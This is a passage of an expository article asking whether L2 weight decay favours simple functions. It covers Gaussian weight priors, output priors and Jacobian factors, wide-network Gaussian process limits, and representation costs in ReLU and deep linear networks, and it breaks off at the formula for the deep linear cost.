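# Does L2 weight decay favour simple functions? Priors on weights and priors on what a neural network computes

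## Weight decay, Gaussian priors and what counts as a simple function

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks that pulls every weight a little towards zero at each training step. It dates from the 1980s and is still a standard part of training large networks. Writers usually give two explanations together for why it helps. The first is statistical. Shrinking the weights amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, that they come from a bell curve centred on zero, which is called a Gaussian prior. The second is that small weights produce simple functions, and that simple functions generalise, meaning they stay accurate on examples outside the training data. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) recently combined the two, listing weight decay among the techniques that steer training towards simplicity and describing it as a Gaussian prior over the parameters. The statistical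 explanation takes only a few lines of algebra to derive. It is much harder to say whether a Gaussian prior over weights favours simple functions, because the weights of a network and the function it computes are different things.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. We write w for the full list of weights and f_w for the function the network computes with them. This function takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output f_w(x), such as a probability for each of ten labels. The architecture (how many units the network has and how they connect) stays fixed while the weights change. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights w to the function f_w.

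Training looks for weights that fit a set of n examples. A training loss L(w) measures the misfit, for instance as the sum of squared differences between the network's outputs and the right answers. Gradient descent starts from small random weights, computes the gradient ∇L(w), which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The number η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation and adds some noise.

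Each unit in the network takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, a property called positive homogeneity. So multiplying all the weights going into a unit by ten and dividing all the weights coming out of it by ten doesn't change f_w, which means the same function can have small weights or large ones. If the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, this rescaling raises the sum of their squares from 2 to 100.01.

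### The penalty and where it came from

The L2 penalty adds a term to the training loss, so that training minimises L(w) + λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength. The gradient of the extra term is 2λw, and the training step becomes

w ← (1 − 2ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

Each training step multiplies the weights by a factor just below one before applying the gradient of the data loss, hence the name weight decay. (Many texts write the penalty as λ/2 times ‖w‖², which removes the factor of 2 from its gradient.) The L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent under plain gradient descent and SGD. Most large networks are now trained with optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight and apply the decay separately. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, points out that this decoupling breaks the classical Bayesian interpretation.

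Statisticians already knew the penalty as ridge regression. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay*, a chapter of an online textbook, motivates it with two noisy thermometers side by side. A linear model that gives them weights 1 and 1 makes almost the same predictions as one with weights 501 and −499, as long as the readings agree. When they differ slightly, the second model multiplies the difference about five hundredfold. The squared norms are 2 and 500,002, so even a tiny λ is enough to favour the first model. Small weights are clearly sensible here, but in a linear model different weights give different functions (as long as the two readings can differ), so penalising the weights is the same as penalising the functions. This is not necessarily true of a ReLU network, where different weights can give the same function.

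*Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting* (Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman) credits weight decay in neural networks to Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both in 1987. In *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, Plaut and Hinton (1987) reduced each weight by 0.001% at every update, and described the result as a compromise between minimising the error and minimising the sum of squared weights. They generated fresh training examples throughout, so the network had no fixed set to memorise, and the benefit they stressed was that the weights became easier to interpret, rather than simplicity. Useless weights shrink towards zero, and the size of a remaining weight indicates how much the task depends on it.

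In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, Krogh and Hertz (1991) gave a theory of why decay improves generalisation. They began with a linear network that has fewer examples than weights, so infinitely many weight settings fit the data perfectly. Even slight decay removes the part of the weights that the data leave undetermined, and training ends at the solution with the smallest norm. If the training targets are noisy, the right amount of decay also keeps the network from fitting some of the noise.

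Krogh and Hertz's argument for nonlinear networks is looser. The valley curves, there may be several disconnected valleys, and a small decay leads to the smallest-norm point of whichever valley training reaches. They conceded that there is no general proof that this is the best choice, but thought it sensible because the smallest-norm solution is, "in a loose sense", the least complex one, and so probably the one to choose by Ockham's razor. They did not define complexity. In their experiment, a network of about 8,400 weights learned to pronounce English words. Weight decay clearly reduced the squared error on new words, and reduced the share of wrong sounds by a smaller proportion.

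Other authors soon gave "simple" different meanings. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagined sending the weights to a receiver in a code designed for Gaussian numbers. Apart from a fixed overhead, the length of the message is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so weight decay keeps the message short. They called this a crude version of the idea, with the widths of the Gaussians fixed in advance. They noted that even a code that adapts to the weights has a weakness, because it encodes every weight with the same precision, whether or not the predictions need it. The message length also measures only one way of encoding the weights, and is not obviously a measure of the function. Reed and Marks (1999), in the textbook *Neural Smithing*, appealed to smoothness instead. They argued that large weights cause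 sharp transitions in a unit's output, so favouring small ones is a bias for "simple or smooth functions". Short messages and smooth functions are different notions of simplicity, and linking them requires an argument.

### The penalty as a prior

A weight prior p(w) is a probability distribution over a network's weights before any data are seen. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the observed data D. The posterior p(w|D) is the distribution over weights after seeing the data. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(D|w)p(w).

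Now let each weight have an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ², so that p(w) is proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/(2σ²)). Taking negative logarithms gives

−log p(w|D) = −log p(D|w) − log p(w) + constant

−log p(w) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + constant

−log p(w|D) = −log p(D|w) + λ‖w‖² + constant, with λ = 1/(2σ²)

The constants do not depend on w. If the training loss is the negative log-likelihood, the weights that minimise loss plus L2 penalty are exactly those with the highest posterior density. This single setting of the weights is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. A narrower prior corresponds to a stronger penalty. *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) explains that the usual losses correspond to negative log-likelihoods. Squared error is, up to scale, the negative log-likelihood for outputs with Gaussian noise, and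 cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is the negative log-likelihood for class labels.

Software usually averages the loss over the n examples, and dividing the whole objective by n gives λ = 1/(2nσ²). An engineer who doubles the data and leaves λ unchanged therefore halves the variance of the implied prior, probably without meaning to.

Dive into Deep Learning tests the formula on a linear model with 200 inputs and 300 examples, where the noise has variance 1 and every true weight is 0.1. Setting σ to 0.1 gives λ = 1/6 in the notation used here. After 50 passes through the data, the loss on new examples was 0.75 to 1.04 in four runs with the penalty and 1.08 to 1.80 without it. Stopping the unpenalised runs at their best point did almost as well, at 0.81 to 1.03. The prior had the right scale because the true weights were known. Nobody has that knowledge for a deep network,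 and a λ chosen by trial and error is hard to regard as a prior belief.

Weigend and colleagues had already interpreted their penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, developed this idea into a fuller method. The method compares models by their evidence, which is the probability of the data under a model, averaged over its weight prior. According to MacKay's abstract, the evidence automatically embodies Occam's razor by penalising models that are too flexible. MacKay's razor compares whole models, such as networks with different numbers of hidden units, and does not show which functions a Gaussian prior favours within any one network.

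### One setting of the weights, or all of them

MAP estimation makes predictions from the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density, whereas marginalisation averages the predictions of every setting, weighted by posterior probability. The results can differ greatly. Suppose the posterior has a tall, thin spike that holds 1% of the probability and a low, broad hill that holds the other 99%. The MAP estimate is at the top of the spike, but the averaged prediction comes almost entirely from the hill, because probability depends on volume as well as density. With millions of weights, differences in volume can be enormous. MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, argued that a classifier's outputs should come from marginalising, and found that even a simple approximation to the average improved on the single most probable setting.

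A Gaussian prior on weights can be used to compare functions in two ways. The first is the output prior, which gives each function the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it. The second is representation cost, the smallest squared norm of the weights with which the architecture can compute the function. Suppose a few settings with a very small norm compute function A, and a vast number with a slightly larger norm compute function B. If both functions fit the data equally well, the L2 penalty favours A, but the output prior can still favour B.

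The claim that weight decay is a prior towards simple functions thus combines two questions: what the weight prior implies about functions, and which function training finds under the penalty. Knowing that the weight prior is Gaussian is not enough to answer even the first. Neal (1994) showed that, in very wide networks with Gaussian output weights, random functions can be smooth or as jagged as Brownian motion, depending on the type of unit and the prior for the input weights.

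### Measures of simplicity

Answering either question requires a definition of "simple". Researchers tend to pick a measure because they can compute it or prove something about it. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes such measures as a concrete way to compare the functions of random networks, and notes that simplicity could be defined in other ways. Six measures matter for weight decay.

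| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total bending (a measure of smoothness) | The total change of slope along a curve | A straight line scores 0; a V with slopes −1 and 1 scores 2 |
| Rank | The number of independent directions in the output of a linear map | Turning 100 numbers into 100 copies of their average has rank 1; returning them unchanged has rank 100 |
| Formula length | The size of the shortest logical formula, of a fixed form, for a true-or-false function | As an "or" of "ands", "x₁ and x₂" takes one term; "an odd number of these seven inputs are true" takes 64 |
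| Compressed length (Lempel-Ziv) | The number of new phrases a compression algorithm meets as it reads through the function's outputs | A row of 128 zeros yields few phrases; 128 coin flips yield many |
| Circuit size | The smallest number of AND, OR and NOT gates that compute the function | The odd-number function of seven inputs needs at most 24 gates |
| Kolmogorov complexity | The length of the shortest program that computes the object | A few lines of code print the first million digits of π |

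The odd-number function appears twice because its complexity differs so much between the two rows. An "or" of "ands" has to list every combination of inputs that makes the function true, and the list doubles with each new input. A circuit can process the inputs one at a time and reuse the result so far, so each new input adds four gates.

Kolmogorov complexity is the most general of the six and the least practical. No algorithm can compute it for every object, so experiments often use Lempel-Ziv instead, which misses patterns such as the digits of π. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very long programs but can matter a great deal on finite data. Musat notes that one could choose the language to suit any notion of simplicity.

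Total change in slope and program length can also rank the same two functions in opposite orders. An example is the wave sin(1000x) and a straight line through the origin whose slope is a number with a million random digits, both for x between 0 and 1. The line's slope never changes, while the wave's slope changes by more than 600,000 in total, so the line is simpler by that measure. But the wave has the shorter program. It takes a few characters to write down, whereas any program for the line has to contain the million digits in some form, because the line's height at x = 1 is its slope. Evidence that small weights go with gentle curves is therefore not by itself evidence that they go with short programs.

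Even a proven preference for simple functions would not by itself explain why networks generalise. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) observes, that explanation also assumes that simpler functions are better. If the true function oscillates rapidly, a prior that favours gentle curves will make it harder to learn.

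## How a distribution over weights becomes a distribution over outputs

One can sample from an output prior by drawing every weight at random from the weight prior, running the network on the inputs of interest and recording the outputs. After many draws, the share of draws that produced a given function approximates that function's probability under the output prior.

Suppose a unit with two weights answers yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and no otherwise, and its only inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first answer depends on the sign of w₁ and the second on the sign of w₁ + w₂, so there are four possible functions. Two independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and equal variance are equally likely to point in any direction in the plane, so each function's probability is the angle its weights occupy divided by 360 degrees. "Yes to both" and "no to both" each occupy 135 degrees, so each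 has probability 37.5%. The two mixed functions each occupy 45 degrees, so each has probability 12.5%. The prior therefore favours constant functions, although it was defined only on weights. A stronger L2 penalty corresponds to a narrower Gaussian, but here it gives the same prior over functions, because multiplying both weights by a positive number never changes an answer.

### The output prior as an integral

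For discrete outputs such as yes and no, the same calculation in general form is

P(f) = ∫ p(w) 1[f_w = f] dw

where 1[f_w = f] equals 1 if the weights w compute f and 0 otherwise. The integral is the volume of the region of weights that compute f, with each part of the region weighted by its prior density. Real-valued outputs need a probability density instead:

p(f) = ∫ p(w) δ(f_w − f) dw

The symbol δ is the Dirac delta, an idealised spike that is zero everywhere except at zero and has total area 1. It picks out the weights that compute f.

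Both forms appear in Wolpert's *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*, which treats a function as a list of its output values on a finite set of inputs. Wolpert argued that real inputs are always finite in number because measuring devices and computers have finite accuracy. The function computed by a network with ten outputs and 1,000 possible inputs is then a point in a 10,000-dimensional space. The form of the integral depends on how the number of weights compares with the number of output values.

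If a network has fewer weights than output values, it can reach only a lower-dimensional part of the space of functions. For example, a network with one weight w might return tanh(wx), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. As w varies, the outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 trace a curve inside a square. The ordinary density, per unit of area, is infinite on the curve and zero everywhere else, so it can't rank the functions the network can compute. One of Wolpert's remedies is to measure density per unit of length along the curve.

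If there are more weights than output values, infinitely many weight settings usually give the same outputs, and the integral must include all of them. In the simplest case, a single output o = w₁w₂, the pairs (1, 6), (2, 3) and infinitely many others all give 6. Such products tend to be close to zero, since one small factor is enough to make the product small. With standard Gaussian weights, o falls within 0.01 of zero 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a single standard Gaussian.

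Wolpert considered this second case relatively rare. It is common now, at least if we count only the training examples as inputs. A classifier with ten outputs and a million weights has 600,000 output values on 60,000 training images, fewer than its weights. On all possible images, the same classifier has far more output values than weights.

### The Jacobian factor

The remaining case, with equal numbers of weights and output values, is the easiest to analyse. Where different weights give different functions,

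p(f_w) = p(w) / |det J(w)|

Here J(w), the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of every output value with respect to every weight. Its determinant measures how fast the outputs change as the weights change. Suppose a single output changes a tenth as fast as a single weight. The probability in a small interval of weights then ends up in an output interval a tenth as wide, so the density there is ten times as high. In a linear model the determinant is the same everywhere, so it doesn't affect the ranking of functions. In a nonlinear network, functions gain density wherever the outputs are insensitive to the weights.

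Real networks also have symmetries. Swapping two hidden units, for example, changes the weights but not the function. Wolpert handled this by multiplying the right-hand side by the number of equivalent weight settings, assuming that this number is the same for every function and that equivalent settings are equally probable.

One output o = tanh(w), with w Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², is enough to show how much the factor matters. The derivative of tanh(w) is 1 − o², so the density of the output is

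p(o) = exp(−w²/(2σ²)) / (√(2π) σ (1 − o²)), with w = artanh(o)

The Gaussian in the numerator makes outputs near zero more likely, while the factor 1 − o² in the denominator makes outputs near ±1 more likely, since tanh flattens out there and a wide range of weights produces almost the same output.

| σ | Density at o = 0 | Density at o = 0.9 | Probability that o is beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
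| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 46% |

Setting the derivative of log p(o) with respect to w to zero gives w = 2σ² tanh(w). This equation always has the solution w = 0. When σ² exceeds 1/2, it has two more solutions, and the output density has a dip at zero with a peak on each side. At σ = 1, the peaks are at outputs of about ±0.96. The weight density is highest at zero for every σ, but at σ = 1 the output density is lower at 0 than at 0.9.

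The effect compounds with many weights. In Wolpert's own example, each input to a layer switches on a single weight. Each output is then the tanh of its own weight, so the factors multiply. With 100 such outputs and σ = 1, the weight density is about 10⁴⁷ times higher when all outputs are 0 than when all are 0.9, but the output density is about 10²⁵ times lower. Wolpert used this discrepancy to derive a correction to MAP training.

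Densities need careful handling, however, because they depend on how one measures distance between functions. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, discuss the version of the factor for more output values than weights, where J is no longer square:

p(f_w) = p(w) / √det(JᵀJ)

Qiu and colleagues point out that the result depends on the inputs at which one evaluates the function, and that it is unclear how to choose them. For the network tanh(wx) with σ = 1, the function with w = 1.47 has 1.8 times the density of the zero function if one counts only the output at x = 1. Adding the output at x = 2 raises the ratio to about 4, although the network and the weight prior are unchanged. Qiu and colleagues replace the list of inputs with a probability distribution over inputs, which makes the choice explicit but doesn't remove it. Probabilities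 don't depend on this choice. The chance that w exceeds 1.47 is 7% however one measures distance between functions.

Densities can also be infinite where the determinant is zero. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting any output, so the determinant is zero. Two identical hidden units also make it zero. Moving their weights apart in one direction gives the same function as moving them apart in the opposite direction, since the two results differ only by a swap of the units, so the function's derivative along that direction is zero. Qiu and colleagues show that symmetries make such points almost universal in neural networks. An infinite density doesn't imply a large probability. The density of w₁w₂ is infinite at zero, but the product falls within 0.01 of zero only 3.6% of the time.

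### Very wide networks

For a network with millions of weights these integrals are hopeless to compute directly, but they simplify when the layers are very wide. Take a network with one hidden layer of N units and the output

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ φ(uⱼ·x)

where φ is the nonlinear function, the uⱼ and vⱼ are weights, and b is a bias, a weight that the network adds without multiplying it by any input. Give each vⱼ variance σ_w²/N and the bias variance σ_b². The output is then a sum of many small independent terms, and the central limit theorem makes it approximately Gaussian. The same argument applies to the outputs at several inputs together. A distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is called a Gaussian process. Here its mean is zero, and everything else about it is contained in the kernel

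K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u·x) φ(u·x′)]

which is the covariance between the outputs at x and x′. A kernel that stays high as x′ moves away from x gives functions that change slowly.

Neal proved this limit for one hidden layer. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended it to deep networks by applying the same step to each layer in turn, with each layer's kernel determining the next. Their argument makes the layers infinitely wide one after another. In practice all the layers are finite, so a layer's inputs are only approximately Gaussian and the errors could build up. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the limit still holds when all the layers widen together, for any fixed depth and all the usual nonlinear functions. They also compared Bayesian predictions from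 finite networks with those of the matching Gaussian process on six datasets, and found close agreement on five. The networks and datasets had to be small because sampling from a finite network's posterior takes a lot of computation.

The limit requires the variance of each weight to shrink in proportion to 1/N, and weight decay does not do this automatically. Since λ = 1/(2σ²), λ must double when the width doubles to keep the output prior the same. If the variance stays fixed instead, outputs can become very large. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the output variance. By this formula, a network with five layers of weights, 1,000 units per hidden layer and standard Gaussian weights after the first layer has an output variance of 500⁴ for an input of length 1. Typical outputs are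 then in the hundreds of thousands, even though the prior may have been chosen as a mild preference for small weights.

### What the weight variance does to the kernel

For ReLU networks without biases, the answer is surprisingly little. The kernel in Lee and colleagues then reduces to two rules, where θ is the angle between two inputs as a given layer represents them:

- each layer multiplies the output variance by σ_w²/2
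- each layer replaces cos θ with (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π

The second rule does not contain σ_w², so the weight variance does not affect the correlation between outputs. For two inputs at right angles, that correlation is 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. Depth makes these random functions flatter relative to the size of their outputs, and the weight variance changes only that size.

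This also holds for finite networks, because of positive homogeneity. Multiplying every weight in a bias-free ReLU network with L layers by c > 0 multiplies its output by cᴸ at every input. Total bending scales by the same factor, so by that measure smaller weights give simpler functions. But a classifier that picks the class with the largest output gives the same labels as before, so any complexity measure computed from the labels is unchanged. Biases complicate this somewhat, because changing σ_w² alone then changes the size of the input-dependent part of the output relative to the rest.

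In tanh networks, the variance also affects the shape. For small z, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so a network with small weights is nearly linear. With large weights, the units saturate and behave like switches, and a small change in the input can flip many of them. Lee and colleagues distinguish two phases in deep tanh networks. In the ordered phase, the shared biases dominate and different inputs end up with nearly the same output. In the chaotic phase, the weights dominate and similar inputs become less similar as they pass through the layers. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) maps the two phases by weight variance and bias variance, with a critical line between them. Without biases, the boundary is at σ_w² = 1.

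For tanh, then, the idea that a narrower weight prior favours simpler functions is partly true, but a narrower prior does not always give better predictions. Lee and colleagues made exact Bayesian predictions with these Gaussian processes on two standard image datasets. Accuracy was highest near the critical line and did not keep improving as the weights got smaller. The best σ_w² ranged from 0.10 to 3.48, depending on the dataset, the number of examples and the type of unit. Part of the drop in accuracy far from the line may be numerical, since in a deep network the differences between kernel values become too small for the computer to represent.

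The Gaussian limit also depends on the weights being independent. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) studies priors under which the weights are dependent and possibly heavy-tailed. The infinitely wide network is then a mixture of Gaussians with a random covariance. The independent Gaussian prior that corresponds to weight decay is a special case.

### Finite networks and heavy tails

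At finite width, the output at a given input is still exactly Gaussian once the values of the last hidden layer are fixed, with variance proportional to the sum of their squares. But the hidden values are random too, so the overall distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. This mixture has heavier tails than a single Gaussian, so extreme outputs are more common. Each further layer adds another source of variation.

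Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, worked out how quickly the tails get heavier with depth. In layer ℓ, the probability that a unit's absolute value exceeds u falls off roughly as exp(−u^(2/ℓ)), up to constants. The tail is Gaussian in the first layer, exponential in the second and heavier still in later layers. The result covers ReLU and similar activation functions that grow without limit. Functions such as tanh have bounded outputs, so they don't produce heavy tails.

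They used this result to interpret weight decay. Taking the negative logarithm of the prior on a unit gives a penalty of about |u|² in the first layer, |u| in the second and |u|^(2/ℓ) in layer ℓ. Statisticians use the penalty |u| to push coefficients to exactly zero, so an L2 penalty on the weights might favour networks in which few units are active. The theorem suggests this but does not establish it, because it describes only the tails of the prior, whereas a push towards zero depends on the shape of the density near zero. The interpretation also puts the dependence between units into a separate term that nobody has worked out.

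Two groups independently derived the full distribution of the output at a single input, for networks without biases. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks*, describe the ReLU case as a mixture of linear networks. For a given input, each hidden unit is active with probability one half, and the active units form a smaller linear network. If every unit in a layer is inactive, the output is exactly zero. This happens 58% of the time with three hidden layers of two units and 0.3% of the time with three layers of ten. It almost never happens at realistic widths.

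Noci and colleagues obtained a simple formula for the kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy the tails are, which equals 3 for a Gaussian. For a ReLU network with L layers of weights and m units in each hidden layer, it is

kurtosis = 3 ((m + 5)/m)^(L−1)

With ten layers, the kurtosis is 4.7 at width 100 and 3.1 at width 1,000. With fifty layers at width 100, it is 33. The kurtosis therefore depends on the ratio of depth to width. If both grow in proportion, with L = γm, the kurtosis tends to 3e^(5γ) and the output never becomes Gaussian. Its moments approach those of a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent log-normal one. In simulations at width 100, with depths from 1 to 50, this product matched the output distribution very closely.

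These exact results show how large the output is likely to be at a single input, but simplicity depends on how outputs at different inputs are related. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats several inputs together. It approximates their joint output distribution by a Gaussian density multiplied by an explicit polynomial correction, and bounds the error in the probability of any event. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan had warned that corrections of this form miss the heavy tails, because a Gaussian multiplied by a polynomial still falls off quickly. The two results are compatible because extreme outputs are so rare in a wide network that even a large relative error in their probability is only a tiny absolute error.

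For moderately deep and very wide networks, then, the kernel is still the main guide to which functions the prior favours, and these need not be simple. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that the outputs of a wide random network at different inputs become nearly independent under certain conditions on the nonlinear function and on settings such as the weight variance. Knowing such a network's output at one input barely helps predict its output at another, so the function resembles a table of random numbers, even though every weight comes from a Gaussian centred on zero.

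## What the L2 penalty costs each function

The output prior adds up the probability of every weight setting that computes a function, whereas the L2 penalty depends only on the setting with the smallest squared norm. In the earlier example o = w₁w₂, the pairs (1, 6) and (2, 3) both give 6, with squared norms of 37 and 13. The smallest squared norm that gives 6 is 12, at (√6, √6). All three pairs fit the data equally well, so minimising the penalty selects (√6, √6), and the effective penalty on the output 6 is 12.

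The representation cost generalises this price to any function:

R(f) = min ‖w‖² over all weights w with f_w = f

Minimising over weights and minimising over functions then give the same answer:

min over w of [loss(f_w) + λ‖w‖²] = min over f of [loss(f) + λR(f)]

To see why, we can group the weight settings by the function they compute. The loss is constant within a group, so the member with the smallest norm has the lowest total, loss(f) + λR(f). The best setting overall is the best member of the group where this total is lowest. The argument works for any architecture and any loss that depends on the weights only through the function.

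In Bayesian terms, exp(−R(f)/(2σ²)) is proportional to the highest prior density among weights that compute f, not to the probability of f under the output prior.

The penalty ‖w‖² is the same in every network, but R depends on the architecture, so the same weight decay can favour quite different functions. (Papers also define R differently, some halving the squared norm and others dividing it by the number of layers. R here means the full squared norm.)

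### Two-layer ReLU networks

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units computes

f(x) = c + Σᵢ vᵢ ReLU(uᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Suppose for now that the penalty covers the weights uᵢ and vᵢ but not the biases. By positive homogeneity, multiplying uᵢ and bᵢ by some t > 0 and dividing vᵢ by t leaves f unchanged. The unit's share of the penalty becomes t²‖uᵢ‖² + vᵢ²/t². The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means says that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so

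t²‖uᵢ‖² + vᵢ²/t² ≥ 2|vᵢ|‖uᵢ‖

The right-hand side doesn't depend on t, and choosing t² = |vᵢ|/‖uᵢ‖ makes the two sides equal. Therefore

R(f) = min 2 Σᵢ |vᵢ|‖uᵢ‖

over all the ways of building f from ReLU units. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, give this proof, which follows earlier work by Neyshabur and colleagues.

If we rescale every uᵢ to length 1, the minimum penalty is twice the sum of the absolute values |vᵢ|. This is an L1 penalty, which behaves quite differently from a sum of squares. Suppose we replace a unit that has outgoing weight 1 with ten copies that each have outgoing weight 0.1. If the incoming weights were fixed and the L2 penalty covered only the outgoing ones, it would fall from 1 to 0.1, so it would favour splitting a unit into many copies. When the penalty covers both layers, its minimum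 is the same for the ten copies as for the original unit.

### One input: the cost of bending

With a single input, each unit contributes one kink, where the slope changes by |vᵢuᵢ|. The sum of the |vᵢuᵢ| is therefore at least the total bending of the curve. There is a second lower bound. Each unit is flat on one side of its kink, so it contributes to the slope at only one end of the line, and the two end slopes of f can't add up to more than the sum of the |vᵢuᵢ|. Savarese and colleagues proved that the larger of the two bounds is exact:

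R(f) = 2 max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

At a kink, the integral counts the jump in slope. (The original formula has no factor of 2, because it uses half the squared norm.)

| Function | Total bending | Size of the sum of end slopes | R(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line x | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The absolute value of x | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| One kink at 0, slope 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Slope rising evenly from 0 to 1 between x = −1 and x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
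| Sawtooth: ten teeth with slopes 1 and −1, flat outside | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Sawtooth: ten teeth of height 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, flat outside | 800 | 0 | 1,600 |

In the first two rows, a straight line has the same penalty as a V, because a ReLU network needs two units to build the line, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Theorists often add an unpenalised linear term to the network, so the penalty is zero for lines and depends only on total bending. The two sawtooth functions both have ten teeth, but the steeper one has twenty times the penalty.

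The third and fourth rows matter most for the question of simplicity. One function has a single sharp corner. The other follows the smooth curve (x + 1)²/4 between −1 and 1 and agrees with the first everywhere else. An exact copy of the curve would need infinitely many units, so R is defined for such functions as the limit of the penalties of ever closer approximations. Ten units that each change the slope by a tenth come close, and their total penalty is 10 × 2 × 0.1 = 2, the same as for the single corner. So the penalty doesn't measure the number of pieces. If all the training data lie outside the interval from −1 to 1, the two functions fit the data equally well and have the same penalty.

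Savarese and colleagues showed that joining the data points with straight lines always gives an exact fit with the smallest possible L2 penalty, but usually not the only one. They trained two networks, with 20 and 100 hidden units, on the same ten points with very weak weight decay. Both reached the smallest possible penalty but computed visibly different functions, because changing the slope gradually incurs no larger a penalty than changing it all at once.

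In a two-layer network with one input, L2 weight decay favours simple functions, meaning those with less total bending. This holds provided that training finds the global minimum and the network has about as many hidden units as training examples.

### Penalising the biases

Whether to include the biases in the penalty looks like a technicality. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, show that it can decide whether the cheapest fit has few kinks or many. With the biases included, the same rescaling argument gives a cost of 2|vᵢ|√(uᵢ² + bᵢ²) per unit. The unit's kink is at x = −bᵢ/uᵢ, so this equals 2|vᵢuᵢ|√(1 + x²). If the network also has a free linear term, the formula becomes

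R(f) = 2 ∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx

A kink at x = 0 adds the same penalty as before, but a kink at x = 3 adds 3.2 times as much. The single kink still has a penalty of 2, but the smooth curve, which tied with it in the table, now has a penalty of 2.30. This is because √(1 + x²) curves upwards, so its average over several positions is greater than its value at the average position. Merging neighbouring kinks that bend the same way into one kink at their average position therefore lowers the penalty, and it changes the function only between the kinks.

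Boursier and Flammarion proved that when the biases are penalised too, only one exact fit has the smallest penalty, and it has at most n − 1 kinks for n data points. It also has the fewest kinks of any exact fit, as long as the data contain no six consecutive points where the line joining them keeps bending the same way. Data from a function with a few straight pieces meet this condition, but points on a parabola may not. Without the bias penalty, some of the exact fits with the smallest penalty have infinitely many kinks.

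In Boursier and Flammarion's experiment with 200 hidden units, the network with penalised biases learned a function with two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. Without the bias penalty, the kinks were scattered and part of the curve was almost smooth. But when training started from small weights, both networks learned functions with few kinks. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to gradient descent, which updates biases the same way as other weights. They also say it is unclear how much having few kinks helps generalisation.

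The new penalty depends on where zero is, which is odd for a measure of simplicity. Far from zero, √(1 + x²) is almost a straight line, so merging kinks has almost no advantage. Adding 100 to every input would restore the tie almost completely.

### Several inputs

With more than one input, each unit folds the function along a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and Srebro, 2019) extends the one-dimensional formula to this case, again without penalising biases. It uses the Radon transform, which integrates a function over every hyperplane. The L2 penalty needed to represent f is essentially the total size of the Radon transform of a high-order derivative of f, and the order of the derivative grows with the number of inputs.

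This cost is finite for all sufficiently smooth functions, but it can be infinite for functions that look very simple because they have only a few flat pieces. The pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) has four flat faces and is zero everywhere else. Ongie and Parhi (2026) point out in *Representation Costs in Data Science* that its cost over the whole plane is infinite in a two-layer network but finite in a three-layer one. The folds in a two-layer network's output extend forever, whereas the pyramid's edges have finite length.

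### Deep linear networks

If we remove the ReLUs and the biases, the network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, which amounts to multiplying it by a single matrix A. Depth doesn't add any new functions here, provided the hidden layers are wide enough, but it does change their costs. A matrix stretches its input by different factors along perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values sᵢ, and the number of non-zero ones is its rank. The cost is

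R(A) = L Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/L)

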